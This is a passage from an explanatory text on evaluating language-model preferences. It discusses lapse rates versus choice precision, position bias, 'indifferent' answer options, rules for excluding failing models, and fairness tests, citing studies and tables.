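
If a model does well on obvious pairs, lapses alone probably don't explain a near-even split. Lapses would reduce a 98% preference to a 55% choice rate only if the model answered at random on about nine trials in ten, and its accuracy on obvious pairs would then also fall to about 55%.

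### Lapses and weak preferences

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include lapses in a formal model of choice. For a single decision with K options, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = (1 − ε) × exp(βV(i)) ÷ (the sum of exp(βV(j)) over all options) + ε/K.

V is the value of an option, β is the precision with which choices follow value, and ε is the lapse rate, the probability of choosing among the options uniformly at random. Low precision also makes choices noisier, but the better option is still more likely to be chosen, and increasingly so as the difference in value grows.

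Precision (β) and the size of the values (V) cannot be estimated separately. Doubling every V and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so strong preferences with noisy choice look the same as weak preferences with precise choice. Abels and colleagues deal with this by fixing the scale of the values.

An evaluator needs more than one pair of options to separate lapses from low precision. The table shows three imaginary models that all choose the better option 60% of the time when the two options differ in value by 1.

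| Difference in value | No lapses, low precision | 50% lapses, higher precision | 80% lapses, otherwise always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| 8 | 96% | 75% | 60% |

As the gap between two options widens, accuracy approaches 100% if there are no lapses, but it cannot exceed 1 − ε/2 if the lapse rate is ε. Pairs with large gaps are therefore by far the most useful for estimating lapses. At smaller gaps, lapses change accuracy less, and distinguishing 69% from 67% would take thousands of trials.

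Abels and colleagues applied an extended version of the model to three games about sharing and preserving resources. Three open language models, including Gemma 4 31B, played the games with and without instructions about what to value. For each game, the researchers ran 100 scenarios ten times each to see how much the answers varied when nothing changed, and another 400 once each to cover more trade-offs. Their prior distribution for the lapse rate had a mean of 20%, so an estimate near that figure may mean only that the choices contained little information about lapses.

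Estimating values and decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming near-perfect decisions. But the estimates can predict choices well even if they separate values from errors incorrectly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making.

Their choice rule, like the Thurstonian model, has no term for an option's position in a list. Adding such a term to βV would let the rule represent fixed-position choice.

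Position and lapses should be estimated together, because each can distort the estimate of the other. Suppose the content signal is 0.5, the position term is 4, and the model lapses on one trial in ten. The earlier method of halving the sum of the log-odds then gives a content signal of only 0.13, because lapses pull both rates toward 50% and affect the more extreme one more. An evaluator who finds errors on obvious pairs should include a lapse rate when estimating weak preferences.

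### Offering "indifferent" as an answer

In their study of imaginary users, Ren and colleagues also tried adding "indifferent" and "not enough information" to the two options. They varied the order of the options and the answer codes. The table shows results for questions about colour when the user had no colour preference. "Shift" is the change in the distribution of answers, in percentage points, when the user went from seeking risk to avoiding it, and it should be zero. The last column shows how much of the effect of risk attitude remained on separate questions about risk, where risk attitude should matter.

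| Model | Shift in forced choice | Shift with the extra answers | Answered "indifferent" | Effect kept on risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 97 | 25 | 86% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 73 | 49 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 97 | 35% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 59 | 1 | 99% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39 | 8 | 89% | 95% |

The extra answers helped considerably in Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3.5 9B. OLMo 2 used "indifferent" almost perfectly on the colour questions but lost most of its response to risk on the others, probably because it chose "indifferent" there too. Gemma 2 answered "indifferent" about a third of the time, yet its answers still changed almost completely with the user's attitude to risk, so on most questions it must have given that answer almost only for one of the two risk attitudes.

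An evaluator should offer the extra answers as well as the forced choice, and include pairs for which "indifferent" is the wrong answer. The rates may differ when a model chooses for itself.

Ren and colleagues also told two models that when the options differed only in the neutral attribute, the user would take whichever came first. The models followed this rule with a probability of only 62% to 83%, depending on the model and subject. Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of why GPT-4o constantly chose A may still hold for that model, but these results are some evidence that models don't generally use position to express indifference.

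### Whether to exclude failing models

Dropping models with unusable estimates, as Reusens and colleagues did in their hotel study, makes sense when the aim is to compare what models value. Recording 50% for a model that always picks the first option would be worse, because readers would mistake a failed measurement for indifference.

Excluding models that fail a check causes more trouble when the aim is to relate behaviour to capability. Suppose six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a capability index, and their cycle rates are 24%, 12%, 6%, 6%, 5% and 5%. A straight line fitted to all six falls by 3.3 percentage points for every ten points on the index. Without the two weakest models, it falls by only 0.4. The line through all six describes how models behave in the test, including any format failures. If the two weakest are excluded, the line describes only the models that passed,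 and any weak models among them may be unusual for their level.

Evaluators can publish the trend both with and without the excluded models, as Wang and colleagues did for their task choices, so that readers can use the one that fits their question.

An exclusion rule should use answers other than the ones under study, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the results. For example, a test could include 20 obvious pairs, with the better option first in ten of them, and require 18 correct answers. A model that always picks the first option would get only 10 right and fail. A model that chooses at random would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time would pass in 92% of attempts.

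Strong position bias on close pairs is a weaker reason to exclude a model, because the model's choices may still depend measurably on the content of the options. The evaluator can keep such models and report wide intervals for them. For each model that fails, the evaluator should report its name, its results for each option order, and whether it gave invalid replies, kept choosing the same position or chose almost uniformly.

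### Fairness, neutrality and values

A hiring model that always picks the first candidate will pick each of two groups 50% of the time when an evaluator balances the order. But an employer's software may not balance it. If applicants from one group come first in 70% of the pairs, perhaps because the list is alphabetical, the model will pick that group 70% of the time. Even with a balanced order, each applicant's result depends on their position in the pair, which is irrelevant to the job.

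An even average can also result from opposite biases that cancel out. A model that favoured women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs could choose each sex half the time overall. To test for fairness, an evaluator has to keep the qualifications the same, change the candidate's group and examine the results for each job separately.

In tests by Ren and colleagues, a model is neutral if its choice stays the same when an irrelevant trait changes. This does not require an even split because, as they point out, a person with no colour preference might always take the same colour. A model that always picks one colour can therefore pass the test, and splitting evenly on average does not guarantee a pass.

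A model that splits its choices evenly between two options may still have values. If it gave exactly equal weight to its own payoff and another person's, and had no concern about inequality, it would be indifferent between keeping seven tokens out of ten and giving seven away, and its even split would come from valuing both people's money equally. In one-off questions about dividing money, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested gave the two payoffs about equal weight when they had no instructions about what to value. In the games, the same models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff.
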